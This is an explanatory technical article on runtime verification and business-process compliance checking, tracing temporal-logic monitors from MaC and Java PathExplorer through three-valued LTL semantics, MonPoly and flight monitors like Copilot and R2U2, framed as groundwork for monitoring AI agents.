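# Runtime Verification and Business-Process Compliance Checking as Precursors to Monitoring AI Systems

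## What runtime verification is and where it came from

Runtime verification is a computer science method for checking a system while it runs. The system produces a record of its steps, and a separate program checks that record against a formal rule, usually written in temporal logic. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of how to decide whether a single run satisfies or violates a correctness property.

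Runtime verification took shape around 2000 among researchers who wanted to check conventional software, such as Java programs and the control code of rovers. Business-process compliance checking is a close relative that organisations use to compare the recorded steps of a piece of work (an invoice arrives, a manager signs, a payment goes out) with the rules for that work. Engineers have since begun to monitor systems whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line, such as learned components and LLM agents. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training, such as the network that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts by choosing and calling external tools, for example to send an email, query a database or delete a file. Rezvani, in a dissertation on embedded systems, gives one reason to monitor such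 systems, which is that machine learning in self-driving vehicles makes it harder to rely on tests alone for verification.

### A deletion and its approval

Suppose a company requires approval before its file server deletes anything. The server records each step as an event, and the relevant events are *request*, *approve* and *delete*. The ordered sequence of events from one execution is a trace. Monday's trace is *request*, *approve*, *delete*, and Tuesday's is *request*, *delete*, *approve*. Tuesday's trace violates the policy even though it contains the same events as Monday's, so the rule needs a logic that can express order in time.

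An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at a given point in a trace, such as "an approval happens here". A specification combines atomic propositions into a formal rule that separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. Most specifications in this field use linear temporal logic (LTL) or a variant, with the operators below.

| Operator | Notation | True at a point in the trace if |
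|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at the following point |
| always | G p | p holds now and at every later point |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later point |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every point before that |
| weak until | p W q | p U q holds, or p holds for ever |
| once | O p | p holds now or held at some earlier point |
| since | p S q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every point after that |

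The last two are past-time operators, which look only at what has already happened.

The company's rule becomes G(delete → O approve), meaning that whenever a deletion happens, an approval has already happened. The same rule can be written with a future operator as (¬delete) W approve, meaning that no deletion happens until an approval does. Leucker and Schallhart use a similar formula, ¬p U init, for the requirement that nothing bad happen before a program calls its initialisation function. Their strong "until" also requires that the call eventually happen. A similar requirement would be too strict for deletions, because a week in which nobody approves or deletes anything breaks no policy.

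Writing the formula also settles how many deletions one approval covers, which the English left open. Under this formula, one approval covers every later deletion of any file. If the company meant one approval per file, the formula is wrong, and every monitor built from it has the same mistake. For this reason, *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes a property, which is a set of traces, from a specification, which is a text that denotes such a set. An ambiguous text may leave the set unclear.

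A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports a verdict on the specification. The monitor for the deletion rule needs only one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first *approve*. If a *delete* arrives while the bit is still 0, the verdict is "violated". On Tuesday's trace this happens at the second event, and the approval that follows doesn't change the verdict. After *request* alone, the verdict is "undecided", because later events could either satisfy or violate the rule. The monitor can run alongside the server (online monitoring) or read the log afterwards (offline monitoring).

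### One execution instead of all of them

A tester runs the file server on a chosen list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The tester does not check any other inputs. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* repeats Dijkstra's remark that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

Model checking covers every possible execution of a model, but not of the program itself. An engineer describes the server as a finite-state machine. The model checker turns the negation of the specification into an automaton that accepts exactly the bad traces, then searches for a trace that the machine can produce and the automaton accepts. If the search finds none, no execution of the model violates the specification. The search can be very large, because a system of m concurrent components with two states each can have 2^m combined states, or about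 10^15 for fifty components. In *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications*, Lee, Kannan and colleagues (1999) argued for monitoring because an implementation contains more detail than its design and may depart from it, so a proof about the design does not rule out errors in the code.

Runtime verification checks the execution that is actually taking place rather than all possible executions. A monitor only has to establish that a single trace belongs to a set, which is a simpler problem than establishing that one set of traces lies inside another, as model checking must. Runtime verification also requires no model, so it works on library code without source and on programs whose environment can't be described in advance. Leucker and Schallhart suggest that leaving a monitor in the finished product amounts to "testing forever".

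A drawback of runtime verification is that it checks only the executions that occur. Suppose one forgotten branch of the server's code deletes files without approval and runs only at the end of the year. A model checker could find the problem in March if its model includes the branch, but the monitor will find it only when the branch runs on 31 December.

A monitor may also detect an error too late. *Java-MaC* (Kim, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2004) addresses the objection that reporting an imminent crash helps nobody, replying that many errors are subtle and do not bring a system down at once, so users have time to recover. That reply suits a slowly failing controller better than a deleted file, where only a check before the action would help.

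### Two sources of correctness

Any of these methods needs a definition of correct behaviour. Before 1977, the usual definition treated a program as a function that takes an input, halts, and returns a right or wrong output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this leaves out operating systems and real-time programs, which do not normally halt. Their correctness has to be defined over the whole execution.

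Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of statement. An invariance, written G p in the notation above, always holds, such as that two programs are never both inside code that only one may occupy. An eventuality, written G(p → F q), connects a situation to a later one, such as that the system eventually grants every request. Pnueli also proved that a procedure can decide whether such statements are true of any system with finitely many states. His logic did not cover deadlines, so it made no difference whether a response took ten milliseconds or ten seconds. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls in *Temporal Logic* (2010) that Pnueli's logic at first sounded to him like one more useless formalism, but that he went to a Stanford seminar on it anyway.

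Program checking, which Manuel Blum and his co-authors developed from 1988, still treated a program as a function but checked each result as it came out. In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh informally define a checker for a function f as a procedure that may call the program being checked and that, with high probability, outputs "correct" if the program computes f correctly and "incorrect" if it does not. The simplest case comes from school arithmetic, where one can check that a − b is c by adding b to c and seeing whether the sum is a.

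Sorting is a less trivial example. A checker can confirm in one pass that the output is in ascending order, but confirming that it contains the same numbers as the input is about as hard as sorting them again. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a solution in which the sorting program also outputs a list of each number's position in the original input. The checker can then do the second check in one pass too, without assuming that the sorting program is correct.

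These checks work because subtraction and sorting have mathematical definitions. A railway gate controller has no such definition, since it computes no final answer and what matters is whether the gate comes down in time. Sampath Kannan, who had worked on program checkers with Blum, ran into this problem in the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) project, which ran at the University of Pennsylvania from 1997 to 2002. The project used temporal logic to define correctness instead, so that an execution is correct if its events obey a rule about their order and timing. MaC still used program checking for numerical routines, where the monitor can record a method's arguments and return value and test one against the other.

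### The two levels of MaC

A railway engineer thinks in terms of a train in the crossing, but the program represents the train's position only as a number in a variable called `train_position`. Lee and colleagues therefore divided the specification between two languages. The Primitive Event Definition Language (PEDL) defines events in terms of the program's variables and methods. The Meta Event Definition Language (MEDL) imports those events by name and defines the rules over them, without referring to the program.

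MaC distinguishes events, which occur at an instant (such as a call to the method `close()`), from conditions, which hold over a period of time (such as "the gate is down"). The monitor therefore treats an event as not having happened if no report of it arrives, but treats a variable as unchanged if no new value arrives. Both inferences are sound only if the reporting is complete.

Three programs, all generated automatically from the two scripts, carry out the monitoring at run time. The filter is a set of small probes inserted into the compiled program. It sends a message with the new value whenever a monitored variable changes, and another whenever a monitored method starts or ends. The event recogniser applies the PEDL definitions to these messages and produces timestamped events. The checker evaluates the MEDL rules.

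Lee and colleagues give the example of a rule that a gate must be down within 30 seconds of the signal to close it, unless a signal to open it comes first. The PEDL script defines *CloseGate* as the start of the method `close()`, *OpenGate* as the start of `open()`, and *Gate_Down* as the condition that the variable `gatePosition` has the value for "down". The MEDL script stores the time of the latest *CloseGate* in an auxiliary variable. It also defines an interval that begins with a *CloseGate* while the gate is not down and ends when either *OpenGate* occurs or *Gate_Down* becomes true. Throughout that interval, the current time must be less than the stored time plus 30. If `close()` starts at second 100, the rule holds if the gate is down at second 118, but is broken if the interval is still open at second 130.

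The checker takes the current time from the last message it received. A gate that jams halfway may not change any monitored variable, so no message would be sent and the alarm would be delayed until the next one arrived. Kim and colleagues later let the filter send timestamps at fixed intervals to save bandwidth (10 bytes per second instead of 8,000 in their example), which would also keep the checker's time up to date.

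The deletion rule can be written in the same two levels. The lower level defines *Approve* as the start of one method and *Delete* as the start of another. At the upper level, *Approve* sets an auxiliary variable to true, and a *Delete* while that variable is false raises an alarm. If the company moves to a new server whose methods have other names, it has to rewrite the two definitions but not the rule. Kim and colleagues count this reuse and more natural-sounding rules among the main benefits of the split.

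The system's designer defines the link between the levels, and no part of MaC checks it. Published examples show how easily it can change. In 1999 Lee and colleagues defined a train as in the crossing when `train_position` was below 800. In 2004 Kim and colleagues defined it as between 600 and 800, because their crossing began at 600. Under the older definition, a train at position 100 on the newer track would count as in the crossing, even though it was far from the gate. The verdicts would be wrong even though the rule and the checker were both correct. With program variables, a designer can at least get the definition exactly right, since the variable either is or is not above 600.

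When two threads of a program write to the same variable, their reports can reach the monitor in a different order from the writes, and the monitor would then check a rule about order against a sequence that never occurred. Java-MaC, the version of MaC for Java, therefore allows each probe to lock the variable until it has sent its report. Probes apparently add little to a program's size or running time. In four case studies, including a network routing protocol and an emulator for a swarm of small aircraft, they increased the program's size by between 0.1% and 2.5%. Kim and colleagues could give a figure for the slowdown in only one of the four, a simulated inverted pendulum, which ran 1% slower. MaC could at first only detect violations, but course slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2010) list a third language, for feeding corrective actions back into the running system.

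### Java PathExplorer and the workshop of 2001

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund had helped build a model checker for Java and had run into the state explosion problem. He and Grigore Rosu turned to checking single executions instead, with a tool called Java PathExplorer. In *Specification and Error Pattern Based Program Monitoring*, Havelund, Johnson and Rosu describe the approach as a combination of testing and formal methods, and credit MaC with the idea of splitting the specification into two scripts. One script ties abstract true-or-false flags to the program, and the other states the requirements in terms of those flags.

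Java PathExplorer accepted both future-time and past-time LTL. For a traffic light, a future-time rule is G(green → (¬red U yellow)), which means that after green, the light can't turn red until it has been yellow. The past-time version is G(red → (¬green S yellow)), which means that whenever the light is red, it must have been yellow earlier and not green since. The two rules are not quite equivalent, because a trace that starts with red violates only the past-time rule.

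Past-time rules are easy to monitor because each operator needs only its own previous value. For example, "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step ago. Java PathExplorer kept the latest value of each part of the formula and updated them all at every event, so it didn't need to store the trace.

The tool's best-known early find came from its deadlock detector, not from temporal logic. Havelund and colleagues report an experiment on a 90,000-line C++ program that controlled a rover, in which monitoring exposed a potential deadlock (a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever) that testing had missed. They had switched on only the detector, a special-purpose algorithm that looks for cycles in the way a program acquires locks. Their temporal rules were also limited, because a flag could record that a program had opened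 a file but not which file.

Havelund and Rosu organised the first Workshop on Runtime Verification, which gave the field its name. It took place in Paris on 23 July 2001, alongside a larger conference on computer-aided verification (dblp, *1st RV@CAV 2001*), and became a conference in its own right in 2010. Bartocci and colleagues write that research on monitoring is much older than the name, and that other communities do the same work under other names.

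## What a monitor can decide from an unfinished trace

Linear temporal logic describes infinite traces. Pnueli designed it for programs that do not normally halt, so "always" covers every later point and "eventually" sets no deadline. A monitor has only the trace so far. That was enough to decide the deletion rule once Tuesday's second event occurred, but other rules remain undecided however many events the monitor reads.

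Early tools dealt with this by fixing what a formula means on a trace that stops. Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer*, treated a finite trace as an infinite one in which the last event repeats forever. Suppose every request must eventually get an answer, G(request → F answer), and someone stops the server just after a request. The repeated last event contains no answer, so the tool reports a violation, although the answer might have come a second later. In *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues got the same result with EAGLE, their rule language for monitors, by counting an "eventually" still open at the end of the trace as false and an "always" still open as true.

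Both conventions suit a finished test run but are little use on a live server, where some request is nearly always waiting. Havelund and Rosu also noticed that their convention changes the logic. The formula F(G p ∨ G ¬p) means that p eventually stays true or stays false. It holds on every finite trace, because p is either true or false at the last event, but fails on an infinite trace in which p keeps alternating. Their experiments led them to suspect that plain LTL might not be the best language for monitoring.

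### Good and bad prefixes

The alternative is to keep defining rules over infinite traces and work out what the finite part already settles. A finite trace is a bad prefix for a rule if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the rule, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation does. Under G(delete → O approve), the trace *request*, *delete* is a bad prefix. The trace *request*, *approve* is a good prefix, because one approval covers every later deletion. The trace *request* alone is neither.

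A safety property is a rule for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) gives the example of a system that may take commands from a user only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since. A violation of this rule occurs at a particular event, and nothing the system does later can repair it. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. "Someone eventually approves" is a liveness property because, however long a log runs without an approval, one could still come later.

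Many rules combine safety and liveness. The strong version of the deletion rule, (¬delete) U approve, requires that no deletion come before the first approval (safety) and that an approval eventually come (liveness). Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of infinite traces can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. If nobody ever approves or deletes anything on a server, only the liveness part of the deletion rule fails, and a monitor cannot detect this from any finite log.

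### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, turned good and bad prefixes into a semantics for monitors, which they called LTL₃. Let u be the finite trace so far, φ the formula, and uσ the trace u followed by an infinite trace σ. The verdict on u is

- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every σ;
- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no σ;
- "?" (inconclusive, or undecided) in all other cases.

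Their argument for a third value concerns rules such as G ¬delete, which forbids deletions altogether. Before the first deletion, "true" would be misleading, because the very next event may be a deletion. The monitor for this rule can therefore report "?" or "false" but never "true". The deletion rule is different, since after an approval it really is true, whatever follows. (Where traces do come to an end, as in business processes, researchers use LTL on finite traces with four verdicts, which *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends to arithmetic.)

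In this semantics, the verdicts on a rule's parts don't always determine the verdict on the whole rule. Suppose the company requires that someone eventually approve the yearly clean-up, F approve, and also that nobody approve anything after an audit freeze, G(freeze → G ¬approve). After *request*, *freeze*, each requirement is undecided, but their conjunction is already false, because the approval required by the first would violate the second. The conjunction of two undecided requirements is often undecided too, so no truth table for "and" can give the right verdict in both cases.

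Bauer and colleagues held that LTL₃ has no inductive definition, meaning one built up from the parts of a formula. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows that this is true only of the usual style of definition. It gives an inductive definition that combines families of "definitive sets" instead of single verdicts.

### From a formula to a machine

A monitor can't try infinitely many continuations at each event, so Bauer and colleagues construct a finite-state machine in advance whose states are labeled with the verdicts.

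The construction starts with two formulas, the rule φ and its negation ¬φ. A standard translation turns each into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those on which it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for φ accepts the traces that satisfy the rule, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts those that violate it.

For the deletion rule, two states are enough for each automaton. The automaton for φ starts in a waiting state, moves to an "approved" state at the first *approve*, and stays there whatever follows. Both states are accepting. The waiting state has no transition for *delete*, so the automaton gets stuck if a deletion comes before any approval. The automaton for ¬φ also starts in a waiting state, but it moves to a "deleted" state at the first *delete* and gets stuck if an approval comes first. Only "deleted" is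 accepting.

The next step is an emptiness check on each state, which tests whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace if it started there. Every state passes in the deletion example, but the automaton for the clean-up rule can have a state in which an approval is still due and a freeze forbids it. The automaton can loop in that state forever but can never accept, so the check marks the state as a dead end. Without the check, the monitor would keep waiting for an approval that could no longer help.

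After the check, each automaton can serve as a machine for finite traces that accepts a trace if reading it can end in a state that passed. The machine for φ then rejects exactly the bad prefixes, and the machine for ¬φ rejects exactly the good ones. Either machine could be in several states after the same events, so the construction makes it deterministic by tracking the set of all those states.

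Finally, the construction combines the two machines into one that runs both in parallel. The verdict is "false" if the machine for φ rejects, "true" if the machine for ¬φ rejects, and "?" while both accept. For the deletion rule, the combined machine has three states. It starts at "?", an *approve* takes it to "true" because the machine for ¬φ is stuck, and a *delete* takes it to "false" because the machine for φ is stuck. Since the combined machine computes the three-valued definition exactly, it reports every violation at the first event that makes the violation unavoidable.

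The Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again. In the worst case, a formula of length n may therefore need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Standard algorithms then minimize the machine, and for typical rules the result is very small. When Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, ran Bauer and colleagues' tool on 97 common formulas, no monitor had more than six states.

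The construction also assumes that any event may follow any other. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a more general monitor for an observer who has a model of the system but may see only some of its events. The verdict then depends on what the observer can know. If the model rules out deletions without approval, the monitor can report "true" before any event occurs. But it may have to report "?" at a deletion if the observer can't see approvals, even when the full log would settle the verdict.

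### Rules that never get a verdict

A monitor that has only the trace can never decide whether the request rule, G(request → F answer), holds. After any finite trace of the server, the rule holds if only answers follow and fails if only requests follow. The verdict is therefore "?" after every event, and the smallest monitor for this rule has a single state that always outputs "?".

Researchers call a finite trace an ugly prefix if no further events could turn it into a good or a bad one. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, which means that a definite verdict is always possible, but not guaranteed. The strong deletion rule (¬delete) U approve is monitorable because either a deletion or an approval would settle it. But if neither ever happens, the trace violates the rule and the monitor never reports it.

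Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) refined the definition in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* by asking which verdicts are still possible. A monitor for F p can only report "true", a monitor for G p can only report "false", and a monitor for p U q can report either. This matters because developers attach code to verdicts, for example to write a log entry or raise an alarm, and code attached to an impossible verdict never runs.

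The same check can expose a wrongly written rule. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a component that registers for an event at the start must receive a notification before it deregisters. If the developer mistakenly puts a G in front of the formula, the rule also covers every later registration. Both versions are monitorable, so the older definition doesn't distinguish them, but a monitor can reach the verdict "true" only for the version without the G.

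The usual estimate of the share of rules that are unmonitorable is 44%. It comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, who reported that 43 of 97 formulas were not monitorable. The formulas come from a survey by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues of specification patterns for finite-state verification, which includes model checking, where infinite traces cause no difficulty. Each formula counts once, however often engineers use it, so the 44% describes this catalogue and doesn't measure the share of real monitoring rules that fail. According to Mascle and colleagues, all 43 formulas have one-state monitors, which cannot reach a verdict whatever events occur.

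The count is probably off by one. Chen and colleagues repeated it with a tool and found 42 unmonitorable formulas. They blame the difference on the original count, for which people inspected the monitors by hand. Mascle and colleagues found a formula for which the older tool built a monitor with one state and theirs built one with eight. It may well be the same formula, because the monitor that Chen and colleagues show for the disputed one also has eight states. Of the 55 formulas that Chen and colleagues found monitorable, 40 can only get the verdict "false", so their monitors can report a violation but can never confirm that the formula is satisfied. Another 6 can only get "true", and 9 can get either.

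Mascle and colleagues responded to the 44% by changing the logic. They used robust LTL, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider had introduced earlier. It replaces the single truth value of G p with four bits that record, in order, whether p holds always, always from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. A monitor reports 0, 1 or "?" for each bit. Suppose a drone should stay stable throughout its flight, but wind shakes it during take-off. An ordinary monitor reports "false" and stops. The robust monitor goes from ???? to 0??? when the drone is unstable, and to 0??1 once it has been stable for the first time.

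All 97 formulas are monitorable in robust LTL, and for 76 of them the robust monitor has more distinct outputs than the ordinary one. For the formulas that are monitorable in both logics, the robust monitors are only about 1.5 times as large on average. But a formula counts as monitorable if even one of the four bits can still get a value, and that bit may carry very little information. For the request rule, the last bit changes to 1 at the first event that isn't a request, and the other three stay at "?" forever, so the server's operator learns nothing about whether requests get answers. Adding a deadline would help more, because "every request gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation when the time runs out.

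### Rules about the past

Past-time rules avoid most of these difficulties. Rosu proved that the safety properties are exactly the rules of the form "always P", where P is a condition on the trace up to the present. This explains why so many safety rules are easy to write with "once" and "since", but some are still hard to monitor. For example, a rule could allow a deletion only if the number of requests so far belongs to a particular set. Checking that rule is as hard as testing membership in the set, and no program can do that for some sets. Rosu also showed that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, so no language can express them all.

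Past-time LTL covers a part of this territory that is cheap to monitor. The method of Havelund and Rosu rests on a recurrence for each operator. Write sₙ for the value of "p since q" after event n. Then s₁ = q₁, and for every later event

sₙ = qₙ ∨ (pₙ ∧ sₙ₋₁).

This is Java PathExplorer's update rule for "since" in symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". "Once q" is the special case in which p is always true.

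Under the original approval rule, an approval lasts forever, a weakness that "since" can fix. If the company lets managers withdraw approvals, the rule becomes G(delete → (¬withdraw S approve)), meaning that whenever a deletion happens, an approval has happened and nobody has withdrawn it since. For the trace *request*, *approve*, *delete*, *withdraw*, *delete*, the monitor computes the following values.

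| n | Event | approve | ¬withdraw | sₙ | delete → sₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 0 | 1 | 0 | true |
| 2 | approve | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 3 | delete | 0 | 1 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 1) = 1 | true |
| 4 | withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 ∨ (0 ∧ 1) = 0 | true |
| 5 | delete | 0 | 1 | 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0 | false |

The fifth event breaks the rule. The older version with "once" would have let it pass, because an approval did happen at event 2.

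Havelund and Rosu point out that a past-time formula is true or false at every event, regardless of later events. The last column gives the condition's value at the current event. This is compatible with the three-valued semantics, where the verdict on "always" that condition remains "?" through the first four events and becomes "false" at the fifth. Because the recurrence uses only the current and past events, it can report a violation later than a three-valued monitor. If a rule forbids any event directly after a freeze, a three-valued monitor reports "false" at the freeze, since an infinite trace must have a next event. The recurrence reports the violation one event later.

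If an engineer attaches the monitor to a server that is already running, an approval from the day before is missing from the trace, and the first deletion sets off a false alarm. Havelund and Rosu generally assume that the system had always been in its first observed state before monitoring began, which they call a best guess.

For longer formulas, the monitor updates the inner parts first and the whole formula last. Havelund and Rosu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002) reports that running time grows linearly with the length of the trace, while memory use stays constant. The time per event depends on the size of the formula. The rule above needs one stored bit, however long the log is. Other researchers have since extended past-time logic to networks in which each process has access to only part of the trace.

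### Adding data and deadlines

Under all these rules, approving one file still allows any other to be deleted. A realistic policy would require the file being deleted to have been approved within the last 24 hours, which adds a time limit and a variable for the file.

*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) handles the time limit by adding a time window to "since". The formula p S[a:b] q holds at time k if q held at some time between k − b and k − a, and p has held continuously from then until k. The monitor marks the future times at which the formula could be true. If an approval arrives at hour 10 and lasts for 24 hours, the monitor marks hours 10 to 34. If the approval is withdrawn at hour 20, the monitor erases the remaining marks, so a deletion at hour 30 is a violation. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), an operator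 without a time limit needs only constant storage, while one with a time limit must also maintain its set of marked times.

Bauer and colleagues also extended their three-valued semantics to time limits, using clocks that measure the time since an event last occurred and the time until it next occurs. The clocks for future events were the hard part, because a monitor can't read their values until the event occurs and has to track the constraint until then.

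A simple way to handle data is to run one copy of the monitor for each file, so that an event mentioning `payroll.xls` goes only to the copy for that file. The number of copies can become very large, and Chen and colleagues identify this as the main source of the high overhead of such monitoring. Their analysis of which verdicts are still possible lets a tool discard a copy once it can no longer reach a verdict. In EAGLE, a rule can instead store a value from one event and compare it with later ones. Barringer and colleagues use this to express the requirement that whenever x has some positive value k, y eventually equals k. They treat time as another stored value.

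Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines time limits and data in a single language. Its events have arguments, as in delete(f) for the deletion of file f, and its formulas can quantify over them. The company's policy becomes

G ∀f (delete(f) → O[0,24h] approve(f)).

MonPoly, a tool from David Basin's group at ETH Zurich, monitors rules of this kind, and researchers have since run it on recorded traces of LLM agents. To find violations, it negates the condition inside G, which here gives delete(f) ∧ ¬O[0,24h] approve(f), and outputs every file f that makes the result true. Much like a database, it computes a table of satisfying values for each part of the formula and combines the tables as the formula requires. For "once within 24 hours", it keeps a table of approved files and their approval times, adding a row at each approval and dropping rows older than 24 hours.

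Suppose a manager approves `budget.xls` at 9:00 on Monday and `payroll.xls` at 10:00. When someone deletes `budget.xls` at 15:00 that day, MonPoly finds it in the table and outputs nothing. At 11:00 on Tuesday someone deletes `payroll.xls`. By then both rows are more than 24 hours old, so the table is empty and MonPoly outputs `payroll.xls` and the time. The one-bit monitor for the original rule would have missed this violation.

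The tables have to be finite, which limits the formulas that MonPoly accepts. Infinitely many file names satisfy ¬approve(f), so the tool can't compute a table for that part alone. It can evaluate the policy because delete(f) gives it a finite list of files, from which it removes the approved ones. MonPoly also requires an upper time limit on "eventually". For "every request gets an answer within 24 hours", it gives no verdict on an unanswered request until the timestamps show that the 24 hours have passed. As in MaC, the time comes from the events, so the alarm is delayed if no new events are logged. Memory use is no longer constant either, because it depends on how many different files managers approve within a day. If the policy had no time limit, the table could grow for as long as the server runs.

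### Rules that compare executions

Even MFOTL describes one trace at a time, but some requirements concern several. Suppose that a user without access to the personnel files should learn nothing about them from the server. The user asks for a file called `dismissals.doc`, and the server replies "access denied" if the file exists and "not found" if it doesn't. Either reply is harmless by itself, but the difference between them reveals whether the file exists. A log of one execution can't show this leak because it contains only one of the replies, and detecting the leak requires comparing two executions in which the user did the same thing.

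Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set, so a monitor can check each trace separately. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. A limit on the average response time over all executions is another example, since one slow execution doesn't violate the limit if the others are fast enough.

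HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses many of these rules by quantifying over traces. For the file server, the rule is that any two traces that differ only in the secret files must have the same replies to the user. A monitor that stores earlier traces and compares them with new ones can detect a violation if both traces in an offending pair occur. It can't confirm the rule by observation alone, because the next execution may form an offending pair with an earlier one.

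Some confidentiality rules are even harder to monitor. They require that for every execution in which the secret file exists, the system could also have produced one in which the file doesn't exist and the user sees the same replies. A missing counterpart doesn't prove a violation, however many traces the monitor collects, because the system may be able to produce that counterpart but not have done so yet.

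## Monitors in aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles

Monitors are more constrained on an aircraft than on a file server, which can usually spare memory for a table of approved files and where few people mind a 1% slowdown. Aircraft control software has to meet fixed deadlines, sometimes on a processor with a few kilobytes of memory, and regulators have approved one particular version of the code. In *Copilot*, Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2011) derived four constraints for monitors on such hardware. A monitor must not change the system's behaviour unless the system has violated its specification. It also must not make recertification a burden, disturb the system's timing, or exceed the limits on size, weight and power.

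Certification rules out the probes that MaC inserts into a program, because any change to certified code requires a costly re-evaluation. Probes also make timing hard to predict. *Time-triggered Runtime Verification of Real-time Embedded Systems* points out that if a monitor runs at every relevant event, its workload is uneven, so a burst of events can overload the processor.

### Copilot

Copilot, which researchers at Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace began developing for NASA in 2008, reads the monitored system's variables at fixed intervals. An engineer writes the specification as a set of streams, which are sequences with one value per clock tick. A thermometer's readings form a stream, as do the results of adding, comparing or delaying other streams. At each tick, the monitor updates the streams and calls an alarm function if the current value of a chosen stream is true.

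Copilot translates the specification into C code with only one path through it, so the longest possible running time is the same as the usual one, and memory use is constant. But the monitor misses a variable that changes and changes back between two samples. This matters little for an engine's temperature, which changes gradually, but a monitor for the deletion rule could miss the deletion.

One of Pike and colleagues' examples is an engine that must shut off if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. With one sample every 0.2 seconds, the monitor should raise an alarm if the engine is running and

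tₙ − tₙ₋₁ > 2.3,

where tₙ is the temperature at sample n. But the published formula compares readings that are two samples apart, or 0.4 seconds, so it also raises an alarm for slower rises. The demonstration run in the same report shows the effect. The simulated temperature grows by 30% per sample, and the first alarm comes after a rise of 2.8 degrees over two samples, of which only 1.6 degrees belong to the second. Checking the C code against the formula would not expose this mistake. Pike and colleagues acknowledge that Copilot measures time only in ticks, which leaves engineers to convert seconds by hand.

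The team tested Copilot on a scaled-down Edge 540 aeroplane with five pitot tubes, which measure air pressure so that an aircraft can calculate its airspeed. Four processors shared one tube, and each also had its own. In five flights the team made one processor send different random values to each of the others. Sending inconsistent information to different recipients is called a Byzantine fault. To cope with it, the processors passed on the values they received, so each had three reports of each reading from another processor and could take the majority. Each processor then discarded the extreme values and averaged the rest.

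The team also blocked some of the tubes with a cap and sticky tape. With one or two tubes blocked, the three non-faulty processors still agreed on roughly the same, usable pressure. With three blocked, they agreed on a wrong pressure. The monitors had no measure of airspeed apart from the tubes, so they could check whether the processors agreed but not whether the agreed value was accurate.

A second test concerned MAVLink, a radio protocol for small aircraft. Each MAVLink message starts with a particular byte and contains a checksum, but the same byte can also occur in the middle of a message. If the bytes after it happen to form a valid checksum, a receiver that reconnects at that moment may read a "ghost packet" that nobody sent. An autopilot without further checks could take this packet for a command. The Copilot rule raises an alarm whenever a valid message starts before the previous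 one has ended. It raised 32 alarms on 660 megabytes of logs from several months of tests with a real autopilot.

These were research flights, and Goodloe, Scott and Perez recall in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that the early team never argued to NASA's flight safety staff that its monitors reduced an identified hazard. NASA engineers later asked whether Copilot could protect drone flights against unsafe mode changes and coming too close to other aircraft, which would make the monitors critical flight software. The team rewrote most of Copilot and added a tool that proves that the generated C code behaves exactly as the specification requires. To find mistakes in the specification itself, such as the one in the engine rule, engineers can run the specification in an interpreter or use a theorem prover to check whether it has the properties they expect.

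### R2U2

R2U2, which began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013, also tries to identify the fault behind an alarm. It first filters the sensor readings and compares them with thresholds to obtain atomic propositions (Rozier and Schumann, *R2U2*, 2017). Temporal observers then check formulas over these propositions, and a Bayesian network, which models the probability of causes given their symptoms, estimates which fault is most likely. R2U2 can take its data from the system's communication bus, so it needs no probes in the flight software. On NASA's Swift drone, which already had flight certification, it was only allowed to read from the bus.

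One of its rules for a drone's autopilot is

G(takeoff → F[0,40s] altitude ≥ 600 ft),

meaning that the drone must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the command to take off. R2U2 builds two observers for every future-time formula. One reports the final verdict as soon as the data settle it. If the drone passes 600 feet after 31 seconds, this observer reports success then, and if the drone stays too low, it reports a violation when the 40 seconds run out. The other observer reports "true", "false" or "maybe" at every tick. Other systems on board can use this regular status, and if the reports stop, the monitor itself has failed.

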